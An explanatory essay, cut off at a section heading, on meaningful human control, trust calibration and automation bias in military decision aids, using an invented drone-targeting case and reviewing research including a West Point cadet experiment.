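# Trust, decision time and standardised information in military human-machine teams

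## What is a military human-machine team, and what makes human control responsible?

A military human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to carry out a task. Armed forces use such teams to search drone footage, classify contacts as friendly or hostile, rank possible targets and choose weapons. Usually the machine recommends, a person decides, and that person answers for the result. Whether the person can make a real decision depends on how designers build the team and how commanders use it.

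In an invented case, an operator at a brigade headquarters is watching grainy video from a drone. Software has drawn a red frame round a pickup truck on a farm track and labelled it hostile, with the figure 0.87 beside the label. In one minute the truck will reach a village, and after that no commander would permit a strike. The operator can reject the target or confirm it, in which case a gun battery fires. Her screen also shows the truck's position on a map, and she has no other information.

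Designers and commanders can change three things about her situation. One is how well her trust matches the software's actual reliability, which researchers call trust calibration. Trust is an attitude, her expectation that the software will help her when she is uncertain, whereas reliance is what she does, such as pressing "confirm". Considerable trust is warranted if the software mislabels one truck in fifty on this kind of ground, but much less if it mislabels one in three.

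The decision time frame, here one minute, runs from when she can begin to judge the truck to when her decision takes effect. She has time for a forty-second radio call to ask whether a friendly or humanitarian vehicle is on that track, but not for a second drone, which would take four minutes to arrive. If headquarters had sent her the footage five minutes earlier, she would have had time for both.

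The figure 0.87 is a confidence score, a number that a machine attaches to its output to express how likely it is to be right. It might mean that 87 of every hundred trucks with this score turned out to be hostile, or only that the image resembles the hostile vehicles in the training data. The output is standardised assisting information if designers have fixed its content, scale, wording and layout in advance and every trained user reads them in the same way. Otherwise each operator has to guess what the score means, which uses up part of the minute.

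### Teams, decision aids and weapons

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for using machines that act with some independence. Radio links fail, or the enemy jams them. Some threats, such as hypersonic missiles, move too fast for a person to steer the response. A swarm of robots would also need too many operators. Militaries usually use software that only advises because of the volume of information involved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in its work on operational decisions that commanders have to combine a great deal of information quickly. It recommends assessing the person and the machine as a single system within a given context, since good software and a good operator can still work badly together.

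Military planners often describe a human-machine team as a division of labour in which machines do the tasks they do best and people do the rest. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, finds this view in British and American documents and objects that giving a task to a machine changes the work left for people. For example, a person who used to search video now watches a machine search it, and people are bad at staying vigilant over a process that mostly runs without them.

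The software in the truck case is a decision aid, or what military texts call a decision-support system, which gives a person information or a recommendation for a decision. Such aids long predate AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer aids learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Some aids describe what is there, some predict what will happen, and some recommend what to do, and many do more than one of these. The red frame is a description. If the software had also proposed the gun battery, that would have been a recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that "aid" and "support" name the software's purpose, and that in practice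 it may hinder human judgement.

An autonomous weapon differs in that it selects the target itself. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* uses the definition in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator can override it. Schraagen therefore counts Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, as autonomous weapons, although engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI. Once a crew member switches the gun on, it fires at whatever matches preset limits of speed and angle of approach, while people watch and can shut it down.

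The border is less clear in practice. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, and an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. People make the decision before they launch the torpedo, and the machine carries it out. With the vessel, much of the decision lies in classifying the contact. The mine falls somewhere between, and Van Diggelen and colleagues leave the exact line to expert judgement. Little may separate an aid from a weapon. If an engineer connected the red frame in the truck software directly to the gun battery, the same program, with the same error rate, would become part of an autonomous weapon.

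### Where decision aids enter the targeting cycle

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the truck case, the drone's camera picks up movement (find). Staff and software identify and locate the object (fix), and the camera follows it (track). Someone decides whether to attack it and with which weapon (target), the battery fires (engage), and staff study the result (assess).

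Militaries can use decision aids at every step. Nadibaidze and colleagues list software that detects people and objects in imagery, merges satellite pictures with location data and intercepted communications, nominates and ranks targets, and calculates which weapon would work and how much civilian damage to expect. Software can also compare images from before and after a strike.

Our operator comes in at the fourth step. By then software has chosen which of the hundreds of vehicles in the drone's view to frame in red, and she will never judge the rest. The software has also classed the truck she sees as hostile, so she is asked whether it is a proper target, not what it is. Bode complains more generally that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages, including data preparation. Most of the people involved also work in those earlier stages. Nadibaidze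 and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and Schraagen notes that a planned target may occupy hundreds of people for months.

### In, on and out of the loop

People most often describe the human's role by its position relative to a decision loop. In Bode's account, a person in the loop has to authorise the release of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a time-limited veto. A person is out of the loop (Bode writes "off") when the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight. In the truck case, the operator is in the loop because nothing happens until she confirms. If the battery fired at the end of the minute unless she objected, she would be on the loop. If a commander had released an armed drone over the area that morning to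 attack any vehicle matching a profile, the operator would be out of the loop.

These labels describe where a person can intervene and what the system does if she doesn't. They leave out how long she has to decide, what she knows, and whether she has any grounds for refusing. An operator counts as in the loop whether she has two seconds and a red frame on a screen or two hours, three sources and a lawyer. Bode concludes that a human in the loop may provide reassurance without affecting the decision.

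Short decision time and machine-made information do not necessarily rule out control, however. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, but they hold that the pilot is still in control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates, Roff and Moyes start from what looks like the opposite premise, that a person who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

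The two positions are compatible if the pilot has that clarity, and Horowitz and Scharre's conditions suggest how the pilot would get it. These require that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, weapon and context to be sure of acting lawfully, and that designers have tested the weapon and the forces have trained its users. On this view, much of the pilot's control is established before take-off. Whether current practice is a fair standard remains in dispute. Horowitz and Scharre insist that a usable concept must account for how forces have used weapons to date. Roff and Moyes leave open how far it should do so, because people's control over some existing weapons is already limited.

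### Meaningful human control

Both papers try to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the British campaign group Article 36. In 2011, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be entirely legal. Ministers meanwhile assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and argued that the assurance was too vague to test, since a human sets some parameters of every mission. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Roff and Moyes write that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further definition.

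Meaningful human control is, roughly, the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power to intervene to be answerable for a weapon's effects. Writers disagree about what people must control. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted early on in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase could also refer to control over a weapon system or its critical functions. Writers also disagree about whether meaningful human control should be a new legal requirement. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish those who see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war from those who want an additional requirement that could make a weapon illegal even if it met every existing rule.

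They also disagree about how strict it is. Van Diggelen and colleagues require people to make all moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values, and exclude any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Read literally, this would exclude the red frame, which influences whether the truck's occupants live. Few decision aids could meet this standard, so it is of limited use for telling good aids from bad ones.

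The lists of conditions are more practical and overlap a good deal. Article 36 asked for three things: information, including why an object has been identified as a target; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability. Roff and Moyes add that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that someone or something must be able to intervene in time, which may mean within picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and the potential harm.

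The most detailed list comes from a NATO research team. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, set out its six dimensions and stress that each is a matter of degree. For the operator and the truck they come out like this:

| Dimension of control | The operator's position |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | She can confirm or reject, but cannot order a warning shot or a delay |
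| Ability to change the system's behaviour | She can reject this label, but cannot alter the threshold that produced it |
| Time to decide and act | One minute, enough for a radio call |
| Understanding of the situation | Video and a map position, with nothing about who normally uses the track |
| Understanding of the system | She sees a score without knowing its basis |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | Nobody has told her how often it mistakes civilian pickups for military ones |

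Training or a better display closes some of these gaps. Others need a decision from someone more senior, about thresholds or about when the footage reaches her. People can also exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and against what a system may operate, and sometimes this is the only feasible kind of control.

Governments have not agreed on the term "human control". The United States rejects it in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and speaks instead of appropriate levels of human judgment, arguing that no single threshold fits every system and mission. In the Lieber Institute post *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani acknowledge that this standard is flexible but warn that it can weaken into nominal oversight once operators face large numbers of machine-generated targets. In November 2026 the states in those talks failed to agree on a mandate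 to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

### Nominal control

All these lists are meant to exclude nominal control. Boardman and McNeish describe people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, and who have too little time, understanding or power to affect the system in an informed way. The blame-taking role is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver has no real chance to intervene and is blamed for a design fault.

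The truck case becomes one of nominal control if the radio call takes three minutes instead of forty seconds. The operator still has her button, her authority and her place in the loop, but she can no longer find out in time the one thing that might have changed her mind. Unless the video shows something decisive, her answer will follow the red frame. She could reject every target that she cannot check, but that would make the software useless. She keeps some control only if her superiors accept this rather than replace her with someone who confirms more readily. An outsider reading the log could not tell the two cases apart, because both would record that an operator confirmed the target within the minute.

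### Four kinds of responsibility

The operator can be "responsible" for the strike in several senses. Role responsibility comes with her post, because judging the software's labels is her job whether or not a truck appears. Causal responsibility is the share of the action that she, rather than the machine's output, determined. It is large if she based her decision on the radio call and small if she would have confirmed anything in a red frame. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and what she could have done. Legal responsibility concerns whether a court or court-martial can hold her liable, under rules with their own tests of knowledge and intent.

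In the version with the slow radio, her role is unchanged and her name is on the decision, but she did less to cause the outcome, which removes much of the moral case against her. Similarly, Horowitz and Scharre treat legal accountability and moral responsibility as separate concerns because someone can be accountable on paper even if nobody made the moral judgement that the attack required.

The missing responsibility does not pass to the software. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Responsibility therefore stays with people, but Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a problem of many hands, in which decisions are spread along a chain of command and it can be hard or impossible to assign moral responsibility to a single person. The engineer who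 chose the threshold for a red frame, the staff officer who sent the footage late and the instructor who never explained the score all contributed to the strike, but the log records only the operator's name.

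## How much should an operator trust a decision aid?

Nobody has told the operator in the truck case how often the software mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military one, so she has to judge how far to believe the red frame. Her trust is well calibrated if it matches the software's reliability at this task in this place. The right amount of trust can differ between neighbouring valleys, even with the same software.

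### What trust rests on

Much of the later work on this subject starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that draws on studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators. Lee and See define trust as an expectation of help when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand fully and when events go beyond written procedures, both of which are common in targeting.

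Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. A warship's crew that has watched its radar software classify three hundred airliners correctly has this kind of reason to trust it. Process is how the machine works. An analyst who knows that a program finds vehicles by the heat of their engines can work out that it will miss a lorry whose engine has been off all night, even if she has never seen it fail. Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do, and whether the present use fits that aim. Software built to warn convoys of vehicles ahead may be a poor guide to targets, because its designers could tolerate false warnings that delayed a convoy by only a few minutes.

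A new machine has no record, so trust in it often starts from knowing what it is for. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose trusted it highly from the start. But trust that has only one basis can be fragile, and the operator in the truck case barely has one. She knows that headquarters issued the software to find hostile vehicles, but she doesn't know how it works or how well it has performed.

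### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In Lee and See's account, the simplest way trust can fail to fit a machine is poor calibration. An artillery officer who expects software to be right 95% of the time, when it is right 65% of the time, overtrusts it and may fire on things that needed checking. If the officer expects 65% and the software is right 95% of the time, the battery loses time rechecking good targets.

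Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a sonar classifier is right 95 percent of the time in deep water and 60 percent near a busy harbour, but an operator expects 80 percent in deep water and 76 percent near the harbour. The operator's expectations are almost right on average, but the operator trusts the classifier too little in deep water and too much near the harbour. People need some cue to tell such situations apart. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an AI gave advice that was right 66 percent of the time. With this advice, people were right 67 percent of the time when the AI's confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong, and 78 percent when its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

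Specificity is whether an operator trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. A drone's software may be excellent at finding vehicles but poor at telling whose they are, so an operator should believe that there is a truck in the red frame but doubt the label "hostile". The same software may deserve trust at noon but very little once fog comes in. Lee and See report that people can distinguish between parts, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People are slower to adjust to changes over time. Trust falls and recovers gradually after a fault, so an operator may keep believing a classifier for a while after the weather has made it useless.

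Lee and See found that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large constant one. This is sensible, because gunners can correct for a constant error, such as software that always places targets fifty metres too far north.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

An operator's trust in a decision aid does not by itself determine whether she follows it. She might believe the red frame and still reject the target because the truck is too close to the village, or doubt it and confirm because she has no time to check. Lee and See list workload, confidence in one's own ability and lack of time among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability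 but had little effect on whether they would take its advice. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that stated trust did not predict how much US Army aviators used automation in a simulator, but it tested only 17 aviators and could have missed a weak link.

Reliance covers two behaviours. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and keep "reliance" for not acting while the system is silent. In the truck case, the operator complies if she confirms a vehicle because it has a red frame, and relies on the software when she ignores the hundreds of vehicles without one. Different factors affect the two behaviours, and an operator can be right to do one and wrong to do the other.

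### Why a machine has no single reliability

To match her trust to the software's reliability, the operator would need to know how reliable it is, and a single test figure isn't enough to establish that. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the US Army's 4th Infantry Division had spent a week training software to recognise tanks using "hulks", old vehicles that serve as targets on a firing range. In the exercise that followed, identifying a tank triggered a fire mission. Success there is good evidence that the software can recognise old vehicles on that range, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise a moving tank under camouflage netting among farm lorries. Even within the exercise, the results had limits. *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025) reports the division's commander as saying that the software did well on single targets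 and that future tests would try it on several at once.

A small change can make a decision aid much less accurate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that recognised targets well in perfect conditions but badly after a subtle change. In real conditions it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its own confidence rating was 90 percent. An Air Force general called it "confidently wrong", according to Military Times.

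Enemies also change a machine's reliability on purpose. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a picture of a turtle that an algorithm classified as a gun after changes the human eye could not see. Unlike fog, which degrades a classifier regardless of how much anyone trusts it, an enemy who learns what the classifier responds to can cause errors where operators trust it most. Lee and See therefore suggest that distinguishing failures caused by an enemy from ordinary ones may help in some systems.

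Even in clear weather, with no deception, the value of a flag depends on how common real targets are. Suppose an aid flags 87 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 13 percent of the others. Douer and Meyer gave students an aid with these error rates in a simulated factory inspection, where 40 percent of the items were defective. Suppose the aid screens 2,000 vehicles in a valley where 40 percent are hostile, and 2,000 in another where 5 percent are.

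| | Valley with 40% hostile | Valley with 5% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles | 800 | 100 |
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 696 | 87 |
| Other vehicles | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 156 | 247 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 26% |
| Share of unflagged vehicles that are hostile | 9% | 0.8% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 87% | 87% |

The software is 87 percent accurate in both valleys. An operator who believes a flag in the first valley will be right about four times in five. If she believes a flag in the second, she will be wrong about three times in four, because there are so many more harmless vehicles to flag by mistake. But she can trust the absence of a flag more in the second valley, where fewer than one unflagged vehicle in a hundred is hostile, compared with one in eleven in the first. So when she moves to the second valley,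 she should comply with flags less and rely on the absence of a flag more. A general instruction to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would be wrong for one of the two.

### How far a flag should move the operator

Researchers can use signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, to measure how much weight an operator gives a machine. The theory treats the evidence about each vehicle as a value on a scale, such as how closely the vehicle resembles an army truck. Hostile vehicles tend to score higher than others, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At zero, a detector cannot tell the groups apart. The aid with the 87 and 13 percent rates has a d' of 2.3. Douer and Meyer's weaker aid, which caught 69 percent of defects and wrongly flagged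 31 percent of good items, has a d' of 1.

The other quantity is the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a vehicle as hostile. Engineers can move it without changing how well the software tells hostile vehicles from harmless ones. If they raised the threshold of the 2.3 aid until it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless vehicles, it would find only about 49 percent of the hostile ones. In the quiet valley, a flag would then be right about 72 percent of the time instead of 26 percent.

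People have thresholds too. Some evidence is, say, three times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one. The operator should call the vehicle hostile when this ratio is above a threshold β, which Douer and Meyer give as

$$\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}}-V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}}-V_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here p is the probability that the vehicle is hostile before she weighs her own evidence, and each V is the value of an outcome. A correct rejection means leaving a harmless vehicle alone, and a hit means identifying a hostile one. The threshold rises when hostile vehicles are rare and when false alarms do serious harm.

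In the factory task, participants saw a rectangle and judged whether it came from a batch of shorter, good items or longer, defective ones. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for passing a defective one. With 40 percent of items defective, the best threshold without an aid is 1, so a participant should choose whichever batch the length fits better.

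A flag from the better aid raises p from 0.40 to 0.82, and β falls to about 0.15. The participant should then reject the item unless its length is almost seven times as likely for a good item as for a defective one. When the aid doesn't flag the item, p falls to 0.09 and β rises to about 6.7, so the participant should pass it unless its length is almost seven times as likely for a defective item as for a good one. A calibrated operator therefore uses a low threshold when the aid flags an item and a high one when it doesn't.

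The distance between the two thresholds measures how much weight the operator gives the aid. Someone who uses the same threshold in both cases is ignoring the aid, and someone who moves it further than the aid's accuracy justifies is overtrusting it. Participants who could barely tell the items apart by eye should have moved their threshold by 3.9 standard deviations when they had the better aid, but they moved it by 2.0, about half as far. Those who could see the difference well and had the weaker aid moved it by 0.7, which was the right amount.

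By the formula, the best distance between the two thresholds depends on how good the aid and the person are, not on how common targets are, because rarity raises both thresholds together. The flag is therefore equally strong evidence in the quiet valley, but the operator has to start from a lower expectation. If she may confirm a target only when she is 95 percent sure, then after a flag in the first valley, her video would have to be about four times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one. In the quiet valley it would have to be about 54 times as likely, and grainy footage of a pickup will hardly ever be evidence that strong. She can misjudge either the software or how rare targets are in the valley, and learning the software's error rates would correct only the first mistake.

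These calculations assume that the person and the machine make their mistakes independently, as they did in the factory task. In the truck case, both rely on the same video. The software and the operator might misidentify a muddy farm truck with a canvas roof for the same reason, and her agreement would then add little evidence beyond the red frame. The radio call is more useful than a longer look at the screen because it draws on a different source.

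### Objections to trust as the aim

Some critics object to using the word "trust" for machines. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, explain that trust in the traditional sense includes a belief in the other party's goodwill, and that many writers use this moral element to distinguish trust from confidence. Software has no goodwill, so on this view nobody can trust it. Lee and See concede part of this argument. They note that loyalty and shared values are central to trust between people, but that machines have no intentions and are not aware of how their users regard them.

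Balis and O'Neill reply by narrowing "trust" to expectations about how an AI will perform, with no assumption about its motives. Konaev and colleagues similarly define trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do set tasks. Lee and See add that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so trust in its purpose is partly trust in people. These definitions answer the philosophical objection, and the two-valley example works just as well with "expected accuracy" in place of "trust".

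Armed forces do not always use "trust" in the narrow sense, so the practical worry remains. Konaev and colleagues describe a US military vision of machines as "trusted partners" and ask what it would take for personnel to trust an AI as they trust fellow soldiers. An operator who thinks of a truck classifier as a comrade may expect it to notice, as a soldier can, that an order makes no sense or that the truck is full of children. A classifier trained to recognise trucks cannot do this, however accurate it is. Lee and See similarly advise designers to evaluate human-like features, such as conversational speech, with care, because these can create false expectations.

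Another objection concerns how trust is measured. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers often use people's rate of agreement with an AI as a measure of trust or of appropriate reliance. Suppose that software labels 80 of 100 vehicles correctly and that two operators each accept 80 of its labels. One makes no mistakes, accepting every correct label and rejecting every wrong one. The other accepts labels at random, and so accepts about 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. Their agreement rates are identical, but the second operator judges only about 68 of the vehicles correctly, fewer than the software alone.

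*Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this problem by using signal detection theory to separate a person's general readiness to take advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. The two operators above are equally ready to take advice but differ completely in that ability. The method requires researchers to know the truth about each case and to test each person on many cases, which is feasible in a laboratory or an exercise but rarely in combat. It also measures how much weight people give to a machine's advice, which may differ from how much they say they trust the machine.

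Comparing stated trust directly with reliability has its own problems. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting trust during use, found that every session in its logs began in "under-trust", before the user and the AI had communicated. The system calculated the AI's score from many performance and risk measures and the user's score from a narrower set of signals, and this mismatch produced the gap between them. An armed force that used such a gap to decide who needed more training could correct people whose trust was already appropriate.

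Benk and Sokol went further in October 2026. They accept trust calibration for problems with known options and a checkable answer, which decision theorists call small-world problems, but argue that researchers misapply it to large-world problems, where goals, options and consequences are partly unknown. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly, but the hiker finds no shelter on that path, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the answer was justified, but nobody had asked whether to wait, turn back or choose the path with trees. They write that calibration "flattens" the decision to whether to trust the AI.

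The truck case has the same structure. Someone could later check whether the truck belongs to the enemy, so the operator's trust in the label can be right or wrong. But the choice to attack now, wait for the second drone or let the truck go depends on aims and risks that the software does not model. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust in the red frame could still make a bad decision, and she is less likely to consider the alternatives if her training and screen focus only on whether to believe the frame. Existing remedies may add to the problem. *CRiDiT* finds that methods for correcting trust tend to encourage people to use machines more, and its own design had no action suited to reducing over-trust.

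One reply is that calibration was never meant to increase trust. Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and in the quiet valley an operator with appropriate trust would doubt most flags. Another reply is that a more exact theory could include the consequences and aims that a simple accept-or-reject measure omits, as the values in the threshold formula begin to do. Benk and Sokol answer that such theories work only once someone has settled the options and the value of each outcome. Their answer seems right for the decision to attack, but it seems a much weaker objection for the narrower job of classifying a vehicle. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

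Scrutiny doesn't make trust unnecessary either. With one minute and many flagged vehicles, an operator can't question every flag, and knowing where flags are usually wrong helps her choose which ones are worth a forty-second radio call. Checking a flag only helps if she can judge what she finds. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, US Air Force official Luke Cropsey favours restricting AI to narrow uses because people then still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine.

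## Do soldiers trust decision aids too much or too little?

Experiments with military people give only limited support to critics' main worry about military decision aids, which is that operators will do whatever the software recommends. Israeli personnel tended to reject a machine's recommendations, and American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. But none of these experiments took place in combat, and most did not measure whether trust matched a machine's reliability.

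### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias occurs when an operator makes a mistake because she gives a machine's output too much weight. In an error of commission, she acts on wrong advice, for instance by confirming a farmer's pickup as a target because the software put a red frame around it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software gave no alert, for instance by letting an armed truck drive up to an outpost because it had no frame. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which she rejects a machine's correct advice because she gives it too little weight.

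An operator shows automation bias only if she gives a decision aid's advice more weight than its record and her own evidence justify. If she follows software that is right 95 percent of the time, she will sometimes be wrong, but she may well be wrong more often if she ignores it. Experimenters often count every piece of wrong advice that someone follows as automation bias, even when the operator had good reason to trust the software.

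A force can trust its decision aids too much and too little at the same time. The operator in the earlier example who accepted 80 of 100 labels at random accepted 16 wrong ones and rejected 16 right ones. One battery may confirm every flag while its neighbour, which once shelled a tractor on the software's advice, ignores them all. Both faults have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 as cases of too much deference, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988, as a case of too little.

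### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Officers might be expected either to defer to software, because combat rewards speed, or to be harder to mislead, because their training covers military technology and its limits.

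Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail shape with a guide. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds, the last five of them harder. In the test rounds they had either 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer, except in some rounds where they got no advice and their first answer stood.

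The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described the source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or as still in testing and training (low confidence). They also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Half of the eight combinations contained wrong advice, so even a source with "extensive testing" was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The participants didn't know this.

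The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds and the public in 11.6 percent. Cadets changed theirs in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source had high confidence and 4.6 percent when it had low confidence. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The public hardly responded to the description of testing, with rates of 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

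| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, main analysis | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice, descriptive tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

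Kahn and colleagues do not explain why their descriptive tables give switching rates about twice as high as their main analysis. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, but including those rounds would lower the rates only to about 12 percent for the cadets and 20 percent for the public. The cadets switched roughly 40 percent less than the public in both the tables and the main analysis, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute rates.

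The two sets of figures for automation bias are easier to reconcile. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent appear to be shares of all the easier AI rounds. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so this error could not occur. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. In both sets, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch to correct advice as aversion, and their totals appear to include people whose first answer was already correct. By a rough calculation, if half the advice was correct and first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets would have rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer about 30 times out of 59, and the public about 304 times out of 382. Practice had no time limit, so the real numbers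 will differ, but aversion could differ greatly between the two groups even though their reported rates are nearly identical, at 44 and 45 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

### Did training calibrate the cadets' trust?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that their training, including training with AI, probably helped, though they say they cannot prove this.

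Skill could also explain the difference between the two groups. The public got 52 percent right in practice, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source said to be extensively tested, while a cadet who is right three times in four has much less. As the threshold calculation showed, the right weight for advice depends on the operator's own ability, so both groups could have weighed the advice sensibly and still behaved differently. In the larger nine-country sample, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

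The researchers partly answer this objection by adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after this adjustment. But the practice scores come from five rounds without a time limit and measure skill only crudely, so adjusting for them leaves some of the effect of skill in place. In the same model, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, although the model tested only for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

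The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably changed little. But the test also measures how people respond to the word "AI", and that response may well have changed. The cadets were from an American academy and were 72 percent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

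The test used cadets rather than serving officers. They had no experience with a particular decision aid, no commander waiting for an answer and nobody's life at risk. The researchers suggest repeating the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services, who may be more or less likely to trust an aid too much or too little.

The cadets' trust is also hard to call calibrated because the advice was equally unreliable however the experimenters described it. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested, although the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Their response was reasonable, since a description of testing is normally informative. It suggests that they would use honest test results, but not that they would notice when a machine was performing badly. A supplier's exaggerated claims could also mislead them more than they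 would mislead the public.

The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Its results therefore do not cover the hundreds of vehicles in the truck case that the software never framed.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

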